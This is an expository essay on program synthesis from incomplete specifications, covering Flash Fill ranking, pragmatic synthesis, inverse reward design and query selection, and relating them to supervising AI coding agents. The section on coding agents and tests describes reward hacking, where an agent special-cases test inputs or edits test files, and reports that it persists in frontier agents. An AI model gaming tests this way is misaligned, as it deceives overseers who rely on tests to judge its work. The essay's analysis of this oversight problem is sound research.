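# Program synthesis from incomplete specifications and its lessons for supervising AI coding agents

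## Program synthesis and the ways a specification falls short

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a specification, which is a statement of what the program should do. The specification can be a logical formula, a few example inputs with their outputs, a half-finished program or a request in plain English. Software that turns a specification into working code is called a synthesizer. One example is Flash Fill, the Microsoft Excel feature that infers a text transformation from a few typed examples.

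*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the field, describes two recurring difficulties. The number of possible programs is enormous, and it is hard to express and interpret what the user wants. Faster computers and better algorithms have made it much easier to search through possible programs. Progress on capturing the user's intent has been slower, because people almost never write down everything they want.

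### What a synthesizer does

Compilers and synthesizers both turn a description into a program. Solar-Lezama's MIT lecture notes, *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (2018), identify search as the main difference. A compiler applies translation rules on a fixed schedule, whereas a synthesizer searches many possible programs for one that meets the requirements. The distinction isn't sharp, since some compilers search too. *Dimensions in Program Synthesis* (2010) describes a synthesizer by three parts: how the user expresses intent, the space of programs, and the search technique.

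A logical formula expresses intent exactly, but complete formulas are tricky to write. Examples are easier for non-programmers, but they convey much less. Solar-Lezama gives the example factorial(6) = 720, which an enormous number of functions satisfy. A trace, which records the steps as well as the result, narrows the possibilities because 6 × (5 × (4 × (3 × (2 × 1)))) = 720 shows the repeated multiplication.

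The space of programs is often a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one kind of task, which limits what the synthesizer can write. By choosing these limits, the language's designer can supply information that the examples lack. In a general-purpose language such as Python, infinitely many programs turn the list 1 to 8 into the list 8 to 1. Solar-Lezama defines a small list language, with sorting, slicing, joining and recursion, in which the shortest program that fits this single example correctly reverses any list.

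The simplest kind of search is enumeration. The synthesizer builds programs from the language's grammar, runs each complete one on the examples, and stops when one passes. *Narcissus* (2026), a paper on guiding such searches with language models, points out that checking a candidate takes little computation but finding one that passes takes a lot. The number of programs grows exponentially with their size. In 2017, a leading synthesizer of shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10^79 programs. Gulwani and colleagues compare this with the space of 10^5943 programs that a synthesizer would have to explore to discover an expert implementation of MD5, a standard hash function. Symbolic techniques avoid trying programs one at a time. To solve 4n = 28, one can test whole numbers until reaching 7 or divide 28 by 4, and a symbolic synthesizer does something like the division on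 whole sets of programs.

When the specification is incomplete, many programs would pass. If the synthesizer stops at the first one it finds, the order of the search determines which program the user gets.

### From theorem provers to language models

The earliest synthesizers worked by deduction. *PROW* (Waldinger and Lee, 1969) describes a system that accepts a specification in predicate calculus, a formal language of logic. The system works out an algorithm by proving a theorem, then writes the algorithm as a program in LISP. The theorem has the form ∀x ∃z R(x, z), meaning that for every input x there is an output z that stands in the required relation R to it. A constructive proof has to show how to obtain z, and these instructions are the program.

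Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025), in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, work through the small example of a function that checks whether a number n is less than or equal to every element of a list. The proof is by induction on the list. For an empty list the claim holds trivially, so the program returns true. For a list with first element h and remainder t, the claim holds exactly when n ≤ h and the claim holds for t. So the program compares n with h, calls itself on t if the comparison succeeds, and otherwise returns false.

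Waldinger and Lee wrote that PROW's programs were free from logical errors and did not need debugging. That is a fair description with respect to the requirements stated in the specification R. If the person who wrote R forgot a requirement, the proof still succeeds and the program omits it too. R was also hard to write. According to Gulwani and colleagues, a complete formal specification was in many cases as complicated as the program itself.

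By the mid-1970s researchers were trying to synthesize programs from less information. Shaw et al. (1975), in *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples*, inferred certain recursive programs from a single input and its output. Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, also started from one such pair and tried to produce the function the user "obviously" intended (the quotation marks are Hardy's). This was hard because what is obvious depends on knowledge of how people usually program, which Hardy had to build into the system.

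*Imprecise Program Specification* (Balzer, 1975) describes a system that generated a program from a specification in English. The test case was a short description of a real system for distributing messages to offices. One sentence stated that the number of copies sent to an office "is a function of" whether the office had to act on the message or merely be informed. The phrase could mean that the number depended on that alone, or on other things too. Balzer's system used the narrow meaning, but the broad one was intended, so the generated program had a bug that could be found only by watching its behavior. Balzer concluded that programs would still need testing even if the final coding step never made a mistake, since the system might have misread the request earlier.

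Progress then slowed for a long time. Solar-Lezama recounts that the early methods were brittle, that interest moved to machine learning from large amounts of noisy data, and that a revival in the 1990s faded. The next revival lasted. Better constraint solvers allowed larger searches, the Sketch system let programmers write most of a program and leave holes for the synthesizer to fill, and Flash Fill reached Excel in 2013. The synthesized programs were still small, and *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming* (2018) put the practical limit for search-based synthesis at about a dozen lines of code.

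Language models removed that limit. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) builds on neural models of ordinary text rather than on proof, enumeration and constraint solving. Such models accept requests in natural language, which the search-based methods could not use. Solar-Lezama notes that AlphaCode, an early system of this kind, worked from written problem descriptions and tests and placed above the 50th percentile in a programming competition. By 2026 researchers were asking AI systems to write an operating system kernel from scratch. Saying what one wants did not get easier at the same pace, and *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) still describes articulating intent as often the most challenging part of the work.

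### Consistent programs and intended programs

For most purposes, a specification is a constraint on input-output behavior, which can be written as a relation φ(x, y) that holds when y is an acceptable output for the input x. A program P is consistent with the specification if φ(x, P(x)) holds for every x. When the specification is a list of examples (i₁, o₁), …, (iₖ, oₖ), P only has to satisfy P(iⱼ) = oⱼ for each j and can return any output on other inputs. In course slides on program analysis, Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye add that users can also constrain a program's internal structure, as a sketch with holes does, and that what users express is usually incomplete.

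An intended program behaves as the user wants on every input the user cares about, including inputs the specification doesn't cover. There can be many intended programs, since different code can behave identically. The candidate set, often called the version space in the literature, contains the consistent programs that a system is still considering. In these terms, Solar-Lezama's two core problems in programming by example are finding a consistent program and knowing whether it is an intended one.

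A tiny case shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a user wants a function that squares a number and gives one example, f(2) = 4. The programs x + 2, 2x, x² and the constant 4 are all consistent. A second example, f(3) = 9, eliminates three of them, but others survive:

| Program | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2x | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| x² | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| always 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
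| 5x − 6 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| 9 if x is 3, otherwise 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Adding more examples does not remove the ambiguity. If the intended program computes x², then for any finite list of example inputs i₁, …, iₖ, the program x² + (x − i₁)(x − i₂)…(x − iₖ) passes every example and is wrong on every other input. This is because the added product is zero at the examples and nonzero everywhere else. Adding another example rules out this program, but the same construction then produces a new one.

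Restricting the language leaves fewer programs consistent with the examples, but it can also exclude the program the user wanted. If the synthesizer can write only functions of the form ax + b, the examples 2 → 4 and 3 → 9 leave exactly one consistent program, 5x − 6. The user wanted the squaring function, which the language can't express. So finding only one consistent program doesn't prove that it is the right one. In realistic languages, having too many consistent programs is the more common problem. Gulwani and colleagues report up to 10^20 for data-cleaning tasks.

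Users do not always know what they want in advance, although the definition of an intended program also assumes that they do. Gulwani and colleagues write that, for larger applications, users often do not imagine the full scope of their intent until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer. Sometimes, then, the user has no settled intention for the specification to capture, and part of the job is helping them form one.

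### Four ways to get a specification wrong

People often call any bad specification "incomplete", but there are at least four separate defects, and a repair for one can make another worse.

A specification is incomplete when it doesn't constrain what the program does on some inputs that matter. If the tests for an averaging function never include an empty list, a version that crashes on an empty list passes. Some programs that nobody intended will then satisfy the specification.

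A specification is ambiguous when it has several readings. For example, "Delete logs older than 30 days" doesn't specify whether a log's age is counted from its creation or from its last change. Different sets of programs satisfy the two readings, so thorough checking against one gives no protection if the user meant the other. English requests tend to be both ambiguous and incomplete, while input-output examples are nearly always incomplete but seldom ambiguous.

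A wrong specification requires something the user does not want, as when a test asserts that 1900 was a leap year. The program the user wants cannot satisfy such a specification, and a more capable synthesizer will only satisfy the mistaken requirement more reliably.

The last defect is excessive strictness, where a specification accepts some correct programs but rejects others for reasons the user does not care about. For example, a test that compares an error message character by character rejects a correct program that words the message differently. This is the defect to watch for when repairing an incomplete specification, because each new test that excludes bad programs may exclude good ones too.

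### Coding agents and the tests that judge them

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. The supervisor typically supplies a written request, perhaps with some tests, and gets back a large body of code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between an informal request and a program's precise behavior the "intent gap", and argues that AI-generated code amplifies this old problem to an unprecedented scale. Lahiri proposes translating the request into machine-checkable specifications, ranging from a few tests that rule out likely misreadings to full formal specifications. This seems sensible, but the translation can itself be incomplete, ambiguous, wrong or too strict.

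In practice the check is usually a test suite. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, is based on the observation that once agents write more code than any developer can review, oversight depends on automated tests alone. The benchmark has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, exercise features one at a time. Its held-out tests, which the supervisor keeps back to judge the result, combine the same features as real use would. The design assumes that an agent working in good faith from the description and the visible tests could also pass the held-out tests. Even if that is right, an agent may fail them through lack of skill, so a failure does not by itself show bad faith.

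The failure that worries supervisors most is specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking: meeting the stated check in a way that defeats its purpose. The last program in the table above, which returns 9 for the input 3 and otherwise 4, is a small example. An enumerating synthesizer could return that program just because it came up early in the search. A coding agent could write it after reading the tests, and an agent with write access to the test files could change the tests instead. *SpecBench* reports that reward hacking persists even though every frontier agent saturates the visible tests, so a supervisor can learn rather little from a perfect score on them.

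Synthesis researchers have worked for half a century on the assumption that the specification is incomplete. They have built methods for ranking the programs that fit it, asking the user about them, and catching those that fit but are still wrong. In automated program repair, for example, patches can overfit the tests used to select them. Supervisors of coding agents may be able to use these methods, but much of the work was developed for short programs, languages that the designers controlled, and users who could say what the right output was. A method that depends on one of these conditions may fail where that condition does not hold, so each method has to be justified separately for coding agents.

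## Choosing among programs that all fit the examples

A synthesizer that finds many programs consistent with the examples still has to choose one to run. The best-documented case is Flash Fill in Excel. The user types the output for one row of a spreadsheet, and Excel previews the rest of the column. According to Microsoft's *Flash Fill* help page, the user presses Enter to accept the preview.

People don't want to type many examples. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017) reports that Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill until it could learn common tasks from just one. An enormous number of programs can fit a single example, so the result depends heavily on the ranking function, which orders those programs by how likely each is to be the intended one. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a learned ranking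 function and credits it with making Flash Fill usable for millions of people.

In one case, a user had a column of first names and wanted "Mr." before each. The user typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". Flash Fill finds more than 10^7 programs that fit this one example.

### Storing millions of programs in a small graph

Flash Fill represents the programs that fit the examples using version space algebra, which stores the parts of programs once and records how they can combine, instead of listing each program separately. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) applies this method to a small language for editing text. A program in this language builds its output by joining pieces end to end. Each piece is usually a constant string or a substring copied from the input, and the program must specify the left and right edges of each substring.

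There are many ways to describe each edge of a substring. To copy 706 out of 425-706-7709, the left edge could be "just after the first hyphen" or "four characters from the start". Any description of the left edge works with any description of the right edge, so 100 of each make 10,000 substring programs. The synthesizer stores only the two lists, which have 200 entries in total. This structure is called a join, and a join f(E₁, …, Eₙ) stands for |E₁| × … × |Eₙ| programs but takes space proportional to |E₁| + … + |Eₙ|.

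The synthesizer uses paths in a graph to represent the different ways to cut the output into pieces. It makes a node for each position in the output string and draws an edge from every position to every later one. Each edge is labeled with the set of all expressions that produce the part of the output between its two positions. Any path from the first node to the last gives a complete program. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so its graph has 10 nodes and 45 edges. Those 45 edges cover all 2^8 = 256 ways to cut the string into consecutive pieces. The reduction is much larger for longer strings, because the number of edges grows with the square of the length while the number of paths grows exponentially.

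When the user gives a second example, the synthesizer builds a second graph and intersects it with the first. Each node of the new graph is a pair of old nodes, and an edge is kept only if the two old edges have an expression in common. If no program remains, the synthesizer sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that distinguishes them. For example, it can learn to add the area code 425 only to phone numbers that lack one. The same step sometimes exposes a wrong specification. One user of Gulwani's prototype mistakenly turned "Kimberly Jones" into "Kimberley, J." The synthesizer found no condition that separated this row from the others, but it did find a program that fitted all the others, so it suggested "Kimberly, J." instead.

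The synthesizer also has to find the best-ranked program in the graph without listing every program. Singh and Gulwani score programs by features that the synthesizer can compute part by part. On a single edge, it compares the expressions and keeps the best. In a join, it can choose the best left edge and the best right edge separately if no feature depends on both. Some features do, but usually only through a few coarse properties of the other part, so the synthesizer only needs to keep the best choice for each combination of those properties.

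For paths, the method resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It keeps only the best path from the start to each node. This requires features that can be updated as a path grows by one piece, such as the number of pieces, the sum of their scores or the lowest score among them.

### Why the simplest program is not always the right one

Gulwani's first ranking followed Occam's razor, favoring programs with fewer pieces and more general patterns. It also favored copying text from the input over inserting a constant string, since text that is really constant is unlikely to appear in the input by chance.

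Two of Singh and Gulwani's examples show the trouble with rules like these. In the first, "Roger" becomes "Mr. Roger". The "M" must be a constant because the input contains no "M", but the "r" in "Mr." could be a constant or a copy of a letter in "Roger". In the second, the user wants to shorten first names and types "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser". Here the "M" could be a constant or a copy of the first letter. The next rows contain "Simon" and "Louis Johnson", so a constant "M" would give the wrong initial.

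| Example | Program | Pieces | Output for the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Roger | "Mr. " + whole name | 2 | Mr. Simon |
| Mr. Roger | "M" + first letter in lower case + ". " + whole name | 4 | Ms. Simon |
| M.Sipser | "M." + last name | 2 | M.Johnson |
| M.Sipser | first letter + "." + last name | 3 | L.Johnson |

Preferring fewer pieces gives the right program in the first pair but the wrong one in the second, and preferring copying does the opposite. Choosing by the number of pieces alone would be even worse, because the shortest program has one piece and prints "Mr. Roger" in every row.

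People settle such cases at a glance by weighing several clues. The "r" is one character out of nine, and its neighbors "M" and "." are both constants, so it is probably a constant too. The "M" of "M.Sipser" is also a capital in the input, and taking the first capital letter of a name is a common operation. None of these clues is decisive. A ranking function has to give each of them a weight, and choosing the weights by hand is hard.

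### Learning the weights

Singh and Gulwani's ranking function is a weighted sum, f = w₀ + w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ, where the g's are features and the w's are weights learned from past tasks. Each level of the graph has its own function. For substrings, the features include how often the patterns that mark the edges occur in practice and whether the same pattern marks both edges. The latter helps when the user wants "Cambridge" from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". "The third word" and "the text between the first two commas" both fit this example, but on an address in Los Angeles the first gives "Los" and the second gives "Los Angeles". For single pieces, the features include length, changes of case and whether the neighbors are constants.

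Singh and Gulwani labeled programs automatically, using the several examples that came with each training task. They counted a program as correct if it fitted all of the examples, and as incorrect if it fitted at least one but not all. This assumes that there are enough examples to rule out every bad program, which may not always be true.

The training aim is also unusual. Search engines often learn to put all relevant documents above all irrelevant ones. A synthesizer needs only one correct program at the top. Suppose the correct programs score 9, 2 and 1, and the incorrect ones score 8 and 7. An aim that wanted every correct program on top would count several errors here, but the user gets the right output. So Singh and Gulwani compare only the highest-scoring program of each kind:

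loss = Σ sign(highest incorrect score − highest correct score)

The function sums over the training examples, adding 1 when an incorrect program ranks first and subtracting 1 when a correct program does. Gradient descent can't minimize this function directly because its value jumps, so Singh and Gulwani replaced the sign and the maximum with smooth approximations. Training can still get stuck in a poor solution, so they ran it 1,000 times from random starting weights.

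The method was tested on 175 tasks from Excel help forums and the Excel product team, with five examples per task. The old simplicity ranking needed 4.17 examples on average, and the learned ranking needed 1.48. In one random split with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking got 91 tasks (74%) right from a single example and 110 from at most two. The simplicity ranking got none right from one example and 18 from two. Within the five examples, the simplicity ranking failed to learn 72 of the tasks and the learned ranking failed to learn four. The extra computation took about 20 milliseconds per task.

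These gains are large, and training on only 20% of the tasks was enough to achieve most of them (1.52 examples on average). But they are measured against a hand-written rule that did very badly, and about a quarter of the tasks still went wrong after one example.

### Looking at what programs do

Ellis and Gulwani found the "Mr. Roger" problem again in PROSE, the software library that grew out of Flash Fill. A user who put "Dr." in front of "Rebecca" got "Do. Oliver" in the next row, because the chosen program took the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of the name. A ranking learned from program structure led to the same mistake.

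Ellis and Gulwani therefore looked at how programs behave. The faulty program reads the first letter of "Rebecca" twice, once for the "r" and once as part of the name, and intended programs rarely copy overlapping parts of the input. They also looked at the outputs for rows where the user had given no example. In one task the user wanted to close the brackets in codes like "[CPT-00350". Some codes already had a closing bracket, so a simple program that always adds one turns "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]". That output looks unlike the rest of the column, which suggests that the program is wrong.

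Features like these describe whole runs of a program, so the system has to list candidate programs and run them. Ellis and Gulwani reordered up to 1,000 programs from PROSE's own ranking. The table gives the share of tasks on which every output was correct, for 447 text transformation tasks and 488 tasks that involve extracting tables from text files.

| Ranking | Text transformation | Text extraction |
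|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| PROSE | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| Program structure only | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Outputs only | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| All features | 83.5% | 69.2% |

PROSE's developers had tuned it by hand on these same tasks, whereas the learned rankings were tested on tasks outside their training data, so the comparison favors PROSE. Outputs alone predicted correctness better than program structure did. All the methods' scores are somewhat inflated because Ellis and Gulwani added examples to each task until a correct program was on the list of candidates. Even with those added examples, the best ranking was wrong on about one in six transformation tasks.

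### Ranking as probability

One can also read a ranking as a statement about probability. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, write the usual approach as

P(p | D) ∝ 1[p ⊢ D] · P(p)

Here D is the set of examples, and 1[p ⊢ D] is 1 if the program p is consistent with them and 0 if it isn't. P(p) is the prior, the probability of the program before anyone has seen an example. The examples rule out some programs, and the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of the rest. If two programs remain, with priors of 0.006 and 0.002, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. A synthesizer that returns only the first program discards the information that this program has a 25% chance of being wrong.

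Singh and Gulwani's scores use features that depend on the example as well as the program, so they are not quite a prior in this sense. For example, the "r" looks like a constant partly because it is such a small part of this output.

The probabilistic reading also suggests choosing the most probable output rather than the most probable program. Suppose one program has probability 0.4, and two others have 0.3 each and give the same outputs, which differ from the first program's. The first program is the most probable, but the outputs the other two share have a probability of 0.6. Ellis and Gulwani rank this way, by adding up the probabilities of all listed programs that agree on every row.

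### Asking why the user chose these examples

A person picked the examples, often to be helpful, but the formula above treats them as if they had arrived by chance. Pu and colleagues use this choice in what they call pragmatic synthesis, after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people mean beyond what their words literally say. For example, if someone says "some of the apples are red", we usually infer that not all of them are, since otherwise the speaker would have said "all".

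A literal listener L₀ gives equal probability to every program that fits the examples. Given a target program, a speaker S₁ chooses examples in proportion to the probability L₀ would give that program after seeing them. A pragmatic listener L₁ then ranks programs by how likely S₁ would be to choose the observed examples for each one.

Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four cells. The user has an unbroken segment in mind and reveals that cells 2 and 3 belong to it. The segments 2–3, 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4 all fit, and L₀ gives each a probability of 25%. But a user who meant all four cells would probably have revealed one of the end cells, because that rules out more alternatives.

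The calculation for the segment 2–3 starts with the four single facts that are true of it: cell 1 is empty, cell 2 is full, cell 3 is full and cell 4 is empty. Each leaves six possible segments, so S₁ picks "cell 2 is full" first with probability 1/4. After that, "cell 3 is full" and "cell 4 is empty" would each leave four segments, and "cell 1 is empty" would leave three. S₁ therefore picks "cell 3 is full" next with probability (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/3) = 0.3. The product is 0.075. After the same calculation for the other segments, L₁ gives 31% to 2–3, the intuitive answer, which puts it slightly ahead of 1–3 at 28%, 2–4 at 21% and 1–4 at 19%.

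In one study, 48 participants had to get two "robots" to reproduce colored patterns on a 7 × 7 grid by placing a few symbols. One robot was a literal listener and the other a pragmatic one, and both chose among 17,976 programs. Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Many learned to mark the corners of a pattern and let the robot fill in the rest. In a simulation, the pragmatic listener (L₁) also did slightly better than a hand-written prior (3.34 symbols against 3.8), but the simulated speaker was S₁, the speaker that L₁ assumes.

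The original method works only when the programs and examples are few enough to enumerate. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023) replaces the recursive reasoning with one global ranking of all programs and extends the approach to regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. Neither method needs training data from people.

Both need users who choose their examples carefully. In the grid study, that was the users' whole task. But a Flash Fill user will often fill in the top row, whatever it contains, and a synthesizer can then infer little about the intended program from the choice of example. Tests for a coding agent probably fall in between. A developer who tests an odd case likely had a reason, but developers write many tests because they are easy to write.

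### Treating a stated objective as evidence

A related problem arises when the specification is an objective to maximize. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function (a rule that scores the robot's behavior) that favors short routes and penalizes grass. If the robot then encounters lava, which Alice hadn't considered, it may drive straight through if it simply maximizes its reward.

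Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, made with certain situations in mind. In the training world there is no lava. A reward function that gives lava a weight of 0 and one that gives it −100 produce the same behavior there, so Alice could have written either, and the fact that Alice wrote the first is no evidence against the second. Formally, the probability that a designer with true weights w* writes the weights w̃ for a training world M̃ is

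P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the path the robot takes in the training world when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the path's features, such as the amount of grass crossed. E[w* · φ(ξ)] is the average true value of the behavior the written reward produces in training. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*, given the written reward w̃.

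The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible reward functions and have the robot choose the path with the best worst case across the sample. If it maximized the average reward, it would behave as though the average weights were certain. Since some of the sampled functions penalize lava heavily, the robot goes around it. In simulated grid worlds whose test maps were 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It kept this advantage when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava, though the method performed worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target.

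Tests don't specify what a program should do with the inputs they leave out, just as Alice's reward function doesn't specify what to do about lava. The method's drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their experiments also used simulated designers who made simple, random errors. The worlds were small and had a known list of possible rewards, but nobody has such a list for everything a software developer might want.

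### Ranking the samples of a language model

With language models, the candidate set is usually a batch of samples. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, drew up to a million programs per problem and discarded the about 99% that failed the example tests in the problem statement. Thousands could still remain, but the competition format allowed only ten submissions. So AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on new inputs generated by a second model, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs for the new inputs. The method is similar to Ellis and Gulwani's sum over programs that agree, but uses the number of samples in place of probability.

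CodeT, which Microsoft researchers published in the same year, had the language model write tests as well as programs. It grouped programs that passed the same tests and scored each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they passed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, this raised the success rate of one OpenAI model from 47.0% to 65.8% with a single answer per problem. The method relies on wrong programs and wrong tests disagreeing. A model that misreads the request may make the same mistake in both, and then their agreement is weak evidence that the program is correct.

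Selection remained a bottleneck for larger tasks. CodeMonkeys, a Stanford system from January 2025, generated several candidate fixes for each of 500 real bug reports and feature requests in Python projects. For 69.8% of them, at least one candidate passed the benchmark's tests. The system chose among the candidates by having the model write tests and make a final comparison, and its choice passed the benchmark's tests for 57.4%. Today's models are much stronger, but if a request has two readings, most of the candidates may still follow the wrong one.

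### Wrong choices that nobody notices

A wrong program at the top of the ranking looks just like a right one, because it also fits every example and fills the column with plausible text. When Flash Fill was new, John Walkenbach, a well-known author of Excel textbooks, called it a great concept that "can also lead to lots of bad data". *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes his warning that most results will be fine but that there may be exceptions you won't notice without looking very carefully. Better ranking may make such errors less likely to be caught, since people have less reason to check a tool that is usually right.

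Users still had this complaint in 2020. When AlexRadcliff (2020) asked for help on Microsoft's forum in *Flash Fill Not Recognizing Pattern for Tens of Thousands of Rows*, another member replied that Flash Fill isn't reliable and that one has to check every record. Checking tens of thousands of rows defeats the purpose of using Flash Fill.

Gulwani's 2011 prototype already had a partial solution. It ran all the candidate programs on every row, using the compact graph to avoid listing them individually. If all candidates gave the same output, it filled in the cell. If they differed, it filled in the top-ranked output and highlighted the cell, and the user could right-click to choose another output or type a new one. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes the same feature as a way to spare users checking a large spreadsheet by hand.

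Highlighting works well when the candidates disagree on a few unusual rows. But after a single example such as "Mr. Roger", at least one of the 10^7 programs will disagree with the others on almost every row, and highlighting them all doesn't help the user. Mayer and colleagues' FlashProg, an interface that turns disagreements into questions for the user, addresses this by counting only disagreements among highly ranked programs. The result then depends on the ranking again, because a correct program that ranks too low is left out of the comparison.

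Highlighting also can't reveal an error that all the candidates share. If the language can't express the intended program, the remaining candidates may agree on every row and all be wrong, as 5x − 6 was for the user who wanted squares.

A program can produce correct outputs using the wrong rule. Gulwani recounts how a colleague, Ben Zorn, wanted to add up visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". The Flash Fill prototype's language had no built-in way to look for that word, but the prototype still got every row right by counting slashes, because all the addresses in the pictures folder had six and none of the others did. That was good enough for a one-off sum. Used again on next month's data, the same program would also include any page outside the folder whose address had six slashes.

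## Finding the question that best separates the candidates

Highlighting leaves the user to inspect every cell where the candidates disagree. A synthesizer can instead pick one input, ask the user for the correct output, and discard the candidates that give a different one. The answer can't separate candidates that all agree on the input, so the synthesizer needs a distinguishing input, one on which two candidates give different outputs. In the squaring example, the input 3 separates x + 2, 2x, x² and "always 4", because each gives a different output.

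### Asking until no rival remains

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a synthesizer built around this idea. It needs an oracle that can give the correct output for any input, rather than a complete specification. *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) illustrates the approach with the task of changing the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a string of bits to 0s, so that 01101100 becomes 01100000. Few programmers could write a formal specification of this task, but anyone can work out the answer for a given string.

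The user also supplies a library of components, such as addition and bitwise "and". The synthesizer uses each component once, so it only has to decide the order of the components and where each gets its inputs. It encodes these decisions as whole numbers and passes them to a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The synthesizer picks an arbitrary input and asks the oracle for the output.
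2. The solver looks for a program P that fits every answer so far. If there is none, the library can't express the intended program, and the synthesizer reports this.
3. The solver looks for a rival program P′ and a new input x such that P′ also fits every answer so far and P(x) ≠ P′(x).
4. If the solver finds them, the synthesizer asks the oracle about x and goes back to step 2.
5. If no such rival exists, the synthesizer returns P.

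P and P′ can't both give the correct output on x, so every question eliminates at least one program. The library allows only finitely many programs, so the loop must end, and in Jha's experiments it ended after a few rounds. For the bit task, the synthesizer found a four-step program: subtract 1, OR the result with the original string, add 1, and AND the result with the original string. On 01101100 these steps give 01101011, 01101111, 01110000 and finally 01100000.

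Many other synthesizers rely on counterexamples. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) defines a counterexample query as one in which the oracle receives a whole candidate program and returns an input on which the program is wrong, if it can find one. Such a query is hard for a person to answer. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes distinguishing inputs as the method for cases where a complete specification is unavailable or impractical to check against. Malware is one such case, because its writers scramble the code to hinder analysis, but an analyst can still run it and see what it outputs. Jha and colleagues used their method to recover readable programs from scrambled code, including examples drawn from the Conficker and MyDoom viruses.

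When the loop stops, all the remaining programs behave identically on every input, including those the oracle never saw. So P is an intended program if the library can express one and every answer was correct.

The first condition is easy to violate. The user who wanted squares had a language limited to ax + b, so two answers left 5x − 6 as the only candidate and the loop stopped. A question about the input 4 would have exposed the mistake, but the synthesizer asks only when candidates disagree. Jha's remedy is to ask a second oracle to judge the finished program. This brings back the burdensome check, but only once.

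### Why some questions are worth more

Any distinguishing input rules out at least one candidate, but a poor choice can waste the user's time. In *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020) describe a tiny language for programs with two inputs, x and y. A program can return 0, x or y, or it can compare two of these values and return x if the first is at most the second and y otherwise. These programs have only nine distinct behaviors. If the user wants the smaller of the two numbers, the questions (1, 2) and (2, 1) are enough to identify the program. But a synthesizer that only asked about inputs with x = 0 and y ≥ 0 would never finish, because the correct answer would always be 0, which can't rule out the program that always returns 0.

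One way to measure a question's value is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about which candidate is right:

EIG(x) = H(candidates) − Σ p(y | x) · H(candidates after answer y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and p(y | x) is the total probability of the candidates that output y for the input x. H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3 bits. If an input splits them 4 to 4, four remain whatever the answer is, with an entropy of 2 bits, so the question yields 1 bit. If the input splits them 7 to 1, there is a 7/8 chance that seven remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits, and a 1/8 chance that one remains, with an entropy of 0. The expected entropy afterwards is 2.46 bits, so the question yields about 0.54 bits.

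If each question splits the remaining candidates in half, three questions always identify the right one of eight. If each question checks only one candidate, finding the right one takes 4.4 questions on average and seven at worst. The difference grows quickly with the number of candidates, since 20 even splits are enough for a million.

Because each candidate gives a definite output, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the predicted answer, so the synthesizer only has to look for the input whose output is most uncertain. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) informally describe the best question as the one "that we know least about".

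Ji and colleagues use a worst-case rule called minimax branch instead. For each question, it looks at the answer that would leave the most probability among the remaining candidates, and it picks the question for which this amount is smallest:

best question = argmin over q of [ max over a of w(candidates left after answer a to q) ]

Here w is the total prior probability of a set of programs. For the nine-program language, with equal probabilities, the two rules agree about these three questions:

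| Question (x, y) | Split of the nine programs | Most that can remain | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 9 | 9 | 0 bits |
| (0, 1) | 6, 3 | 6 | 0.92 bits |
| (−1, 1) | 4, 4, 1 | 4 | 1.39 bits |

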